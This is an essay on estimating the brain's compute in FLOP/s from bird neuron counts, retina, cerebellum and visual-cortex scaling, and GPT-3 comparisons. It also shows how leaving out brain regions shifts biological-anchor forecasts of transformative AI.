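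Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted the neurons of more than two dozen species. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and parrots and crows had an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon. Ströckens and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance*, suggest that large numbers of pallial neurons explain crows' cognitive abilities.

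So the six-layered sheet isn't necessary for at least monkey-level reasoning. Birds instead group most of the neurons in their pallium in clusters. The pallium still resembles the neocortex in other ways. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* describes how it also has specialised areas and receives signals from the senses through the thalamus. One area works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. There is also some evidence of layers and columns in the pallium's sensory areas, which *NSF Workshop Report* takes to imply that they process information much as the cortex does. Birds therefore count against a strict neocortex-only view but not against the broader idea that intelligence depends mainly on a large number of forebrain neurons that can learn.

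They also weaken the case for a fixed ratio between forebrain and cerebellum. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses Olkowicz and colleagues' data to calculate that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar neuron, compared with 0.98 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals. This means a parrot has about 0.6 cerebellar neurons per pallial neuron, while a typical mammal has nearly four. If parrots reason as well as monkeys with proportionally so few cerebellar neurons, mammals may not need all of theirs for thinking.

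But parrots still use the cerebellum. A cluster of midbrain cells that connects their forebrain to it is exceptionally large compared with that of other birds, and mammals have a similar route through the pons. Parrots may have improved this connection instead of adding cerebellar neurons. If so, their low neuron count is better evidence that the cerebellum can work with fewer neurons than that it is unimportant.

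## Can one region be scaled up to the whole brain, or compared with an AI on its own?

A functional estimate scales up from one region whose job engineers can already do with a computer, so it avoids the question of how much detail a simulated neuron needs:

whole-brain FLOP/s = FLOP/s for the region's job ÷ the region's share of the brain

Scaling one region up to the whole brain only works if the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size. Size could mean mass, number of neurons or number of synapses, and the region's share of the brain is very different for each. The computer being compared with the region also has to do everything the region does, or the estimate for the whole brain will be too low.

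### Starting from the retina

The retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is a common starting point because neuroscientists understand it better than most neural tissue. It sends its output to the brain through about a million ganglion cells. Moravec treated the retina as detecting edges and motion, which took about 100 calculations each in his robot vision programs. People can't tell separate images apart when they arrive faster than about ten a second, so he estimated:

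1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

By his figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000 and got 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Carlsmith compares several other ways to scale up the same 1e9. The table adds totals for the cortex alone, based on its share of the brain's mass (82%), energy use (51%) and neurons (19%), and on its 1.4e14 synapses.

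| Basis for scaling | Whole brain (calculations per second) | Cortex only |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4e12 to 1e14 | 3e12 to 8e13 |
| Energy use | 4e12 | 2e12 |
| Neurons | 1e12 to 1e13 | 2e11 to 2e12 |
| Synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | about 1e14 |

Scaling by mass gives a wide range because published weights for the retina run from 0.02 to 0.4 grams. Counting only the cortex lowers the total by a factor of about five if we scale by neurons, and by much less if we scale by mass. The choice of what to scale by matters far more, because it changes the whole-brain total by up to a factor of a thousand.

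Moravec preferred mass and volume to neuron count because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written about brain emulation, preferred neuron count because the retina and cortex have different structures. If small neurons do less computation, scaling up from the retina by neuron count would underestimate the computation done by the cortex, whose neurons are larger.

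The retina also has fewer connections than the rest of the brain, its signals mostly travel in one direction, and it probably changes less with experience. These differences suggest that the brain might need more compute per gram than the retina. But Moravec argued that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much for survival.

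#### Doing the retina's job or copying its signals

Newer models of the retina give much higher totals. One network that Carlsmith discusses predicts how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. It would use about 2.2e10 FLOP/s for 2,500 cells, or roughly 1e7 per cell, which comes to 1e13 for the retina's million ganglion cells. Another network uses about 1e8 per cell, or 1e14 for the whole retina. Scaling these totals up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

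Moravec's estimate leaves out some of the retina's functions, such as adapting to changes in light and anticipating motion. But Carlsmith doubts that these would need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute. The newer models try to reproduce the signals of individual cells, which is a different task.

Copying a system's signals can take much more compute than doing its job. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, cites a programmer's attempt to imitate a Super Nintendo console perfectly in software. The console's processor ran at about 3 megahertz, but the imitation struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. An estimate of the compute needed for human abilities should allow inexact imitation, as long as it preserves those abilities.

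### Starting from the cerebellum

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated the compute needed for the whole brain by scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The simulation covered about 1e4 neurons and took 1e8 calculations per second, or 1e4 per neuron. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gave 1e15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Applying the same 1e4 per neuron to the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.6e14, but this leaves out the cerebellum, the only region the simulation tested. If the simulation captured everything the cerebellum's neurons do, it is decent evidence that the cerebellum needs about 7e14. It tells us little about the cortex, because a neuron there may have thousands of inputs, while a granule cell in the cerebellum has four.

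In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimates a much higher total, about 1e21 FLOP/s, and argues from this that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. He compares a single neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network often used for images, partly because dendrites can produce local spikes as well as pass signals to the cell body.

Dettmers bases his estimate of the brain's complexity mainly on Purkinje cells, which are neurons in the cerebellum with about 100,000 synapses each. He also writes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, but that the cortex performs almost all of its important functions. If both claims were true, an AI that needed only the important functions could do without most of the compute in his 1e21 estimate.

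Dettmers's synapse counts don't support that split. He gives the average cerebellar neuron about 25,000 synapses and puts three quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum. The cerebellum would then have 1.6e15 synapses, 160 times the 1e13 he gives for the whole brain. His average seems to fit Purkinje cells much better than granule cells, which vastly outnumber them.

If we accept his averages, the cerebrum has 6% to 17% of the brain's synapses. If compute is proportional to synapse count, leaving out the cerebellum would then reduce the 1e21 total to between 6e19 and 1.7e20. But if the average cerebellar neuron has about 730 synapses, as the high count based on rat granule cells suggests, the cerebrum's share rises to between 70% and 87%. Leaving out the cerebellum would then reduce the total much less, but the 1e21 figure itself would no longer be justified.

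### Starting from the visual cortex

Carlsmith also considers scaling up from part of the cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 1e9 operations per picture. Its top five guesses include the right category about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. People can recognise about ten images a second, so running the network at that speed takes about 1e10 FLOP/s.

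He estimates that the primary visual cortex (V1) has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, and the whole visual cortex perhaps 1% to 10%. If the network did everything V1 does, scaling by neuron count would give 3e11 to 3e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same calculation gives about 5e10 to 6e11 FLOP/s for the cortex alone.

These totals are almost certainly too low, because the network does only part of the visual cortex's job. People also see where objects are in space, follow their movement and predict what will happen next. Carlsmith therefore includes two more unknowns, the fraction of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to recognising images and the extra compute a network would need to match people at it:

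whole-brain FLOP/s = 1e10 × extra compute needed ÷ (region's share × fraction used for recognition)

If only 1% of V1's capacity goes to this task and truly matching people takes ten times as much compute, the total rises a thousandfold, to between 3e14 and 3e15 FLOP/s. Neither the 1% nor the tenfold increase comes from a measurement, so the method can give nearly any answer within several orders of magnitude.

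The fraction used for recognition is hard to measure because visual neurons carry many other signals. One experiment Carlsmith cites recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1. The images could explain more than 15% of the variation in spiking in only about half of them.

It is also unclear what "matching people" means. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, some classifiers lost 40% to 45% of their accuracy on a set of more varied photographs, though newer ones had already recovered much of that loss. People can also recognise thousands of individual faces and many more kinds of object than the 1,000 in the test.

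Despite these problems, the visual cortex seems the best of the three starting points for a cortex-only estimate, because it is part of the cortex. Scaling up to the cerebellum by neuron count assumes that each granule cell does as much computation as a cortical neuron. If that seems doubtful, it would be better to scale only to the whole cortex and estimate the cerebellum separately.

### Comparing an AI with only the tissue that does its job

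The same comparison can also show how an existing computer measures up to the brain. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, asked what fraction of a 1e15 FLOP/s machine each AI task would use, and what fraction of a brain a person would use for a similar task.

One of his examples is Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that runs on about 1e9 FLOP/s. Drexler estimated that the equivalent work takes about a thousandth of the human brain, which gives

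1e9 ÷ 0.001 = 1e12 FLOP/s

for the whole brain. The machine would then have the capacity of about 1,000 brains. Other tasks gave similar results, and Drexler concluded that such a machine probably had more raw processing power than a person.

The result for the cortex depends on whether "a thousandth" refers to the brain's neurons or its mass. A thousandth of the brain's neurons is 86 million, or about 0.5% of the number in the cortex, so scaling up to the whole cortex gives about 2e11 FLOP/s. A piece of cortex with a thousandth of the brain's mass has only about 20 million neurons, so scaling up from it gives about 8e11 FLOP/s.

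AI Impacts (2015) summarizes published estimates, including Drexler's comparisons and the work of Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. For the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible, their estimates were 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. Both approaches could be right, because Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the compute needed to copy the brain's workings, while Drexler estimates the compute needed for some of its abilities.

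But people do much more with speech than transcribe it. They recognise the speaker, notice sarcasm and work out what the speaker wants. If "a thousandth of the brain" includes the tissue for any of these, the software does only part of that thousandth's work, so the estimate for the whole brain is too low.

The choice of task also affects the estimate. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than a person. Byrnes finds this plausible, since a network with under 50 million parameters can probably play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Scaling up from chess would therefore give a very low estimate for the whole brain, mostly because human brains are badly suited to chess. Speech and vision are fairer tests because evolution had much longer to improve them.

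### GPT-3 and a tenth of the cortex

Byrnes makes a similar comparison with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020, when arguing that human-level AI could run on very modest hardware. He gives a 75% chance that a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that can perform 8.3e13 FLOP/s, would be enough for an AI that did science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

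His upper limit of 1e14 FLOP/s starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. He assumes at most 1e14 spikes through synapses per second and one operation for each. He also expects that programmers who understood the brain's algorithms could write them directly in software, which might reduce the compute by a further factor of 100 compared with simulating neurons.

Byrnes regards the cerebellum as a workaround for slow signalling between neurons, so a computer wouldn't need it. But omitting the cerebellum would barely change his limit, because the cortex alone may have at least the 1e14 synapses he uses for the whole brain.

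To compare the brain with GPT-3, he estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model. This tenth includes parts of the temporal lobe, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, so it is broader than the language areas alone. He also assumes that one thought takes about 0.3 seconds:

1e14 FLOP/s × 0.1 × 0.3 seconds = 3e12 FLOPs

For GPT-3, he uses about 3e11 FLOPs for a forward and a backward pass, which produce an output and then compute how to adjust the network's weights. On these numbers, GPT-3 needs a tenth as much compute per "thought" as the matching tissue.

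The comparison also gives a compute estimate for the cortex. GPT-3 produces each token with one forward pass, which takes about 3.5e11 FLOPs. One pass every 0.3 seconds requires about 1.2e12 FLOP/s. If that does the work of a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would need about 1.2e13 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain by neuron count gives about 6e13 FLOP/s, which is higher mostly because it assigns each cerebellar granule cell as much compute as a cortical neuron.

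#### Why a commenter disagreed

A commenter on the post agreed with comparing GPT-3 to only part of the cortex, but used different numbers. If the whole brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3e11 FLOPs in 0.3 seconds. He put the two passes through GPT-3 at closer to 8e11 FLOPs, so the brain would use slightly less compute. If the whole brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, GPT-3 would again use less. He concluded that the two use about the same amount of compute, given the uncertainty.

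They disagreed more about what the result means. Byrnes was answering an argument that the brain has so many synapses because spreading information across them saves compute. That explanation seems unlikely if GPT-3 does similar work with less compute. He thinks people's main advantage is that they can work out how to do something new, which depends more on how they learn than on the size of their networks.

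The commenter thought the brain's many synapses help it learn from less data. By his estimate, the language areas perform 1e21 to 1e22 operations over about 30 years, while training GPT-3 took 3e23 operations and nearly a thousand times as much text. He also argued that enlarging GPT-3 alone would be like enlarging the language areas alone, and that neither would produce general intelligence.

Byrnes replied that he was estimating the compute needed to run an AI, not to train one.

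They also disagreed about hardware. The commenter pointed out that a graphics card reaches its full speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. Most pairs of neurons aren't connected, so a dense grid representing them would be mostly zeros. He estimated that running a brain model this way would take 1e17 FLOP/s, and that the cerebellum would take even more because its connections are even sparser. On such hardware, including the cerebellum could add more to the required compute than one would expect from its synapse count. It would add less if programmers could skip the zeros or do the same job with a different design.

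### Do language models match the language areas?

The commenter matched GPT-3 to the brain's language areas because several studies had found that activity inside language models can predict recorded activity in those areas. He took this as evidence that the models and the language areas do mostly the same computation.

Byrnes was not convinced, because two systems can learn similar features from similar data even if their designs differ. He imagined scientists who believed that the visual cortex was a network with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next, when it was really a convolutional network. They would find similar features in similar layers and might conclude that they were right.

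Later work suggests that language models match these areas only in part. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models at many stages of training with recordings from the human language network. The closeness of the match was more strongly related to the models' ability to handle linguistic rules than to their knowledge of the world or their reasoning. Once models exceeded human proficiency in language, further improvement at predicting the next word was no longer associated with a closer match.

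This fits with evidence that some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still do arithmetic, play chess or work out what someone else believes. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in 2024 and argued that language is mainly a tool for communication, not for thought. If they are right, a model that solves a hard mathematics problem is doing something that people do largely outside the language areas.

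The estimate changes considerably with how much brain tissue we match to the model. The table keeps GPT-3's speed at 1.2e12 FLOP/s and varies only the share of the cortex whose work GPT-3 is assumed to do. The 3% and 50% figures are invented to represent a narrow language network and a broad range of mental abilities, respectively.

| Share of the cortex matched to GPT-3 | Estimate for the cortex | Estimate for the whole brain, scaled by neurons |
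|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4e13 FLOP/s | 2e14 FLOP/s |
| 10% | 1.2e13 FLOP/s | 6e13 FLOP/s |
| 50% | 2e12 FLOP/s | 1.3e13 FLOP/s |

The bottom row overrates GPT-3, which reasoned badly. A newer model might deserve that rating but could also use far more compute. But GPT-3 knew more facts than any person, so even the top row may underrate it in some respects. It may be that no single piece of cortex does the same job as a language model.

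### AI systems that do mathematics but can't do housework

The strongest AI systems are now very good at mathematics and programming, while robots still struggle with ordinary physical work in unfamiliar homes. This is better evidence for leaving out motor tissue than most human cases, because paralysed people usually still have their motor tissue, whereas a language model has never controlled a body.

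These systems show that advanced mathematics doesn't require the ability to move, but we can't use them to work out how much compute to subtract from the brain's total, because their networks don't divide into a cortex and a cerebellum. Part of a network could do a job that the cerebellum does in people, and the model's total would already include the compute for that job.

For tasks that AI can already do, it makes more sense to measure the AI's compute directly. For example, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second needs about

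2 × 1e11 × 50 = 1e13 FLOP/s

If an AI running on 1e13 FLOP/s can do a job as well as a person and at least as fast, that much compute is enough for the job, whichever brain regions people use for it. The brain remains useful mainly for estimating the compute needed for abilities that AI doesn't have yet.

Robots lack training data and need hands, sensors and motors that work reliably, so their poor performance doesn't show that movement needs an enormous amount of compute. Byrnes notes that neural networks could already control robots reasonably well in 2023, and thinks each network could be compressed to under a gigabyte.

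One later design gives a rough idea of how the compute might divide. In 2025 the robotics company Figure described a humanoid robot with two networks. One, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and instructions about eight times a second. The other has only 80 million parameters but controls the robot's movements 200 times a second. The movement network has about 1% of the parameters, but if both networks processed the same number of tokens each time they ran, it would account for more than a fifth of the compute:

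movement: 2 × 8e7 × 200 = 3.2e10 FLOP/s per token processed

interpretation: 2 × 7e9 × 8 ≈ 1.1e11 FLOP/s per token processed

The true split depends on how much input each network handles, and the robot is far less capable than a person. Still, the example suggests that fast movement can take a sizeable share of a system's compute even when a small network controls it. Leaving out movement might save a fifth of the compute in a robot like this one, but we can't infer that a fifth of the human brain is unnecessary for thought.

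## How much does the choice of regions change estimates and forecasts?

Leaving out the cerebellum, or the sensory and motor cortex, usually lowers a brain-based estimate by a factor of five or less. Published estimates differ by much more than that, and the choice of regions explains little of the difference.

### What published estimates counted

Most authors tried to count the whole brain. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses a second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, started from 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and assumed 100 signals a second of 5 bits each.

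Carlsmith surveys many other estimates. Two, by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar and by Kurzweil, cover only the cortex. Kurzweil estimated the compute needed to run his pattern recognisers. The survey also includes the region-by-region estimate by Martins and colleagues, a rough calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark, and the range from Sandberg and Bostrom's study of brain emulation.

| Estimate | What it covers | Calculation | Total per second |
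|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Whole brain | 1e15 synapses × 10 impulses | 1e16 synapse operations |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | Cortex | 2.4e14 synapses × 7.5 spikes | 1.8e15 synapse operations |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Whole brain | 1e11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals × 5 bits | 2.5e17, which he gives as 1e17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Whole brain | Several levels of detail | 1e15 to 1e43 FLOPs |
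| Martins and colleagues, 2012 | Whole brain, region by region | Activity of each type of neuron | 4.3e15 spikes through synapses |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | Neocortex | 3e8 recognisers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles | about 1e14 calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Whole brain | 1e11 neurons × 1e4 connections × 1 spike | 1e15 FLOPs |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Whole brain | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes × 1 to 100 FLOPs | 1e13 to 1e17 FLOPs |

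The units differ, so the totals are only roughly comparable, but a narrower scope doesn't always give a smaller number. Sarpeshkar's figure for the cortex is nearly twice Tegmark's for the whole brain, because Sarpeshkar assumed 7.5 spikes a second and Tegmark assumed one.

The firing rate matters most in Bostrom's estimate too. Replacing his 1e11 neurons with the cortex's 16 billion would lower the total by a factor of six, while replacing his 100 signals a second with one would lower it by a factor of a hundred. There is good reason to use the lower rate, because Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If he is even roughly right, Sarpeshkar's rate of 7.5 is also too high.

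Some apparent errors in this literature also change estimates more than leaving out the cerebellum does. Carver Mead, a pioneer of brain-inspired chips, wrote in 1990 that the brain has 1e16 synapses, each of which receives a pulse about ten times a second. That makes 1e17 operations a second, but he gave 1e16. Carlsmith points out a similar mismatch in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Their usual method would multiply 1e15 synapses by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time-steps, which comes to 1e19.

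### Cortical figures in whole-brain sums

A figure for the cortex can easily be reused for the whole brain. In 1997 Sarpeshkar gave 2.4e14 as the number of synapses in the cortex, and in 2010 he gave the same number for the connections among "the brain's neurons". This makes little difference, because the cerebellum's 6e12 to 5e13 synapses would add at most about a fifth to the count. He changed his estimate far more by including learning, firing decisions and the way a signal rises and fades at a synapse, which brought his lower bound to 6e16 FLOP/s.

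Applying a cortical average to every neuron causes a larger error. Tegmark's figure of 10,000 connections per neuron implies 1e15 synapses in the brain, whereas adding up the regions separately gives roughly 1.5e14 to 3e14. By that count, his total is three to seven times too high, and Bostrom's figure of 5,000 per neuron gives a total two to three times too high.

The error can also go the other way. In 1996 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated that the whole brain has 1e10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each. That neuron count is closer to the number in the cortex, and the resulting 1e13 synapses are less than a tenth of the usual count for the cortex alone.

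Carlsmith applies Lennie's cortical firing rates to the whole brain, which could also distort his range. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second, the cortex and cerebellum together would have about 2e13 to 3e13 spikes through synapses per second. If granule cells instead fire three times a second, as in the rat model, the total rises to between 4e13 and 1.7e14. That is up to six times higher, but still well inside his range of 1e13 to 1e15.

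The number of synapses and the firing rate aren't independent either, because every spike uses energy at each synapse it reaches. Carlsmith suggests that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with the higher firing rates. Multiplying the highest synapse count by the highest firing rate could then describe a brain that needs more energy than a body could supply.

Merkle tried to avoid counting synapses by starting from energy. He allowed the brain 10 watts for useful work and calculated that sending an impulse one millimetre takes about 5e-15 joules, which limits the brain to 2e15 millimetres of impulse travel per second. To convert this distance into synapse operations, he assumed that a signal passes one synapse per millimetre as it travels through the brain during image recognition. But a rat granule cell's axon makes about 730 contacts over roughly 4.5 mm, or 160 per millimetre.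 His limit on distance may be sound, but the whole-brain average he used to convert it can be badly wrong for a particular region.

A 2022 comparison of the brain with machine-learning models treats the cerebellum separately instead of using a single average. Counting each synapse as one parameter, it estimates 16 trillion parameters for the cortex and 0.5 to 1 trillion for the cerebellum, so including the cerebellum adds 3% to 6% to the cortical total. The cortical estimate assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, a seventh of the average that AI Impacts uses. Correcting this low figure would reduce the cerebellum's share further, unless the cerebellar count is also too low.

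### From a brain estimate to a date

Bostrom assumed that computing speed would double every 12 to 18 months, so he expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of 1e14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and his own estimate of 1e17 between 2015 and 2024. He noted that raising his estimate tenfold would add only three to five years. By the same arithmetic, cutting it by four fifths would have made the date 2.3 to 3.5 years earlier.

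Supercomputers passed 1e14 in about 2005, but human-level AI didn't follow. Having enough hardware to run a system doesn't help much if you don't know how to build it.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains that this approach treats compute as a key bottleneck, so forecasters can use a measurable quantity to address the harder question of timing. In a comparison with a forecasting tournament, Hadshar describes the result as the probability that the necessary compute would be attainable in a given year. This is not quite the probability that someone will have built the system by then.

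Cotra's main calculation goes like this:

1. Start from a central estimate of about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, drawing on Carlsmith's analysis.
2. Multiply by ten, because AI designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. This gives about 1e16 FLOPs per "subjective second", the time in which the AI handles as much data as a person does in one second.
3. Divide by about 30 to get the number of parameters, around 3e14. The ratio comes from existing neural networks.
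4. Estimate how much data it takes to train that many parameters, and how much compute it takes to process the data.

The formula for the last step is

training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the need for data grows with P. H is the horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds the system has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. The median training requirement ranges from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOPs depending on H, which Cotra calls her biggest source of uncertainty.

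This formula represents the whole brain with a single number, so anyone who wanted to leave out the cerebellum would have to lower F at the start. It isn't obvious that they should leave out movement, because Cotra's examples of valuable work include tying knots, painting and folding things in factories, as well as customer service and programming.

The adjustment for software in step 2 has a larger effect than most choices about regions, and the evidence for it is thin. According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, the adjustment rests partly on comparing things that evolved with things that engineers designed, and partly on comparing AI systems with animals. One example compares an AI that plays the computer game *StarCraft* with a honeybee, because they use similar compute and seem about equally impressive. The essay's author has no idea what that means. The example also compares a system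 that does one job with the entire brain of an animal that flies, navigates and finds food, rather than with only the regions needed for a similar job.

### How many years a region is worth

If P stays in proportion to F, as Cotra assumes, lowering F has a double effect. Each step of training takes less compute, and the smaller network also needs less data. The change in the total is then

new training compute ÷ old training compute = (new F ÷ old F)^(1 + α)

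To turn this into time, we need to know how fast training compute is growing. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate,

years saved = (1 + α) × log(old F ÷ new F) ÷ log(5)

With α = 0, the amount of data stays fixed and training compute is proportional to the compute needed to run the model. With α = 1, the data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is roughly what DeepMind researchers recommended for language models in 2022.

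| Change to the brain estimate | Orders of magnitude | Years saved if α = 0 | Years saved if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one half | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Remove four fifths | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Remove nine tenths | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Move from 1e17 to 1e13 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

If every neuron needs the same compute, leaving out the cerebellum removes four fifths of the total. This makes the forecast one or two years earlier, whereas moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other shifts it by about six to eleven years. The uncertainty about H spans seven orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about ten years at the same rate of growth.

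If compute instead scales with the number of spikes through synapses, leaving out the cerebellum reduces the compute estimate by only 4% to 26%, assuming equal firing rates. With α = 0, that would bring the forecast date forward by ten days to ten weeks.

Even if every neuron counts equally, leaving out the cerebellum may bring the forecast forward by less than the full two years. Cotra derives P, the number of parameters, from F, so a fivefold cut in F also cuts P fivefold. But parameters are more like synapses than neurons, and the cerebellum has few synapses for its number of neurons. If leaving it out lowers F by four fifths but P by only 4% to 26%, the forecast with α = 1 is 1.0 to 1.2 years earlier.

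Removing physical tasks could have a similarly uneven effect. Cotra assumes that a model would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. The upper end is based partly on fighter pilots and competitive gamers, who can react in about a tenth of a second, whereas people speak and read a few words a second. A system that only reads and writes could run less often and needs less total compute. But each run could then use a larger share of that total, which in an ordinary network means more parameters. The compute for training might therefore fall by less than the compute for running the system suggests.

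These conversions depend on the assumed growth rate. Fivefold annual growth requires companies to keep spending more and to find enough chips and electricity. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, removing four fifths would save 2.3 years with α = 0 and 4.6 years with α = 1. Better algorithms would shorten the time saved. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, on top of the fivefold growth, removing four fifths would save seven months with α = 0 and 14 months with α = 1.

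### What forecasts rest on in 2026

When Cotra wrote her report in July 2020, AI systems for programmers mostly completed lines of code. She mentioned one based on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and another with 0.37 billion, and thought such systems already seemed slightly useful for routine work. There was so little performance to measure that comparing computers with the brain was one of the few ways to estimate how far AI still had to go.

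Forecasters now have much more direct evidence. METR, for example, records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Someone who extends the trend in those lengths until the tasks take people months doesn't need an estimate of the brain's compute, so counting or excluding the cerebellum doesn't change their forecast. Growth in compute still matters, because it helps explain why the trend has continued and predict whether it will last.

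A forecaster who extends a trend has to decide how long a task must be before completing it counts as human-level, and has to assume that success on tidy test problems carries over to messier work. A trend in software tasks is also weak evidence about when robots will be able to clean a house.

Surveys are harder to classify. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey may have had a brain-based estimate in mind, even though the survey's definition of AGI doesn't mention the brain.

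Brain comparisons can still serve as a rough check on these forecasts. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but finds it useful for setting limits on timelines. A shift of one or two years matters little for that purpose, but it would matter more to someone who planned around the median as a prediction.

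The choice of regions has a larger effect on estimates of how many human-level systems a given stock of hardware could run. If each system needs a fifth of the compute, the same processors can run five times as many, and hardware growth doesn't shrink that ratio. At Carlsmith's 2020 prices, 1e15 FLOP/s would take ten V100 chips costing about $100,000, and 2e14 FLOP/s would take two costing about $20,000. The real saving could be smaller, because each system also needs memory to store the strengths of its connections, and leaving out the cerebellum may remove few of those connections.
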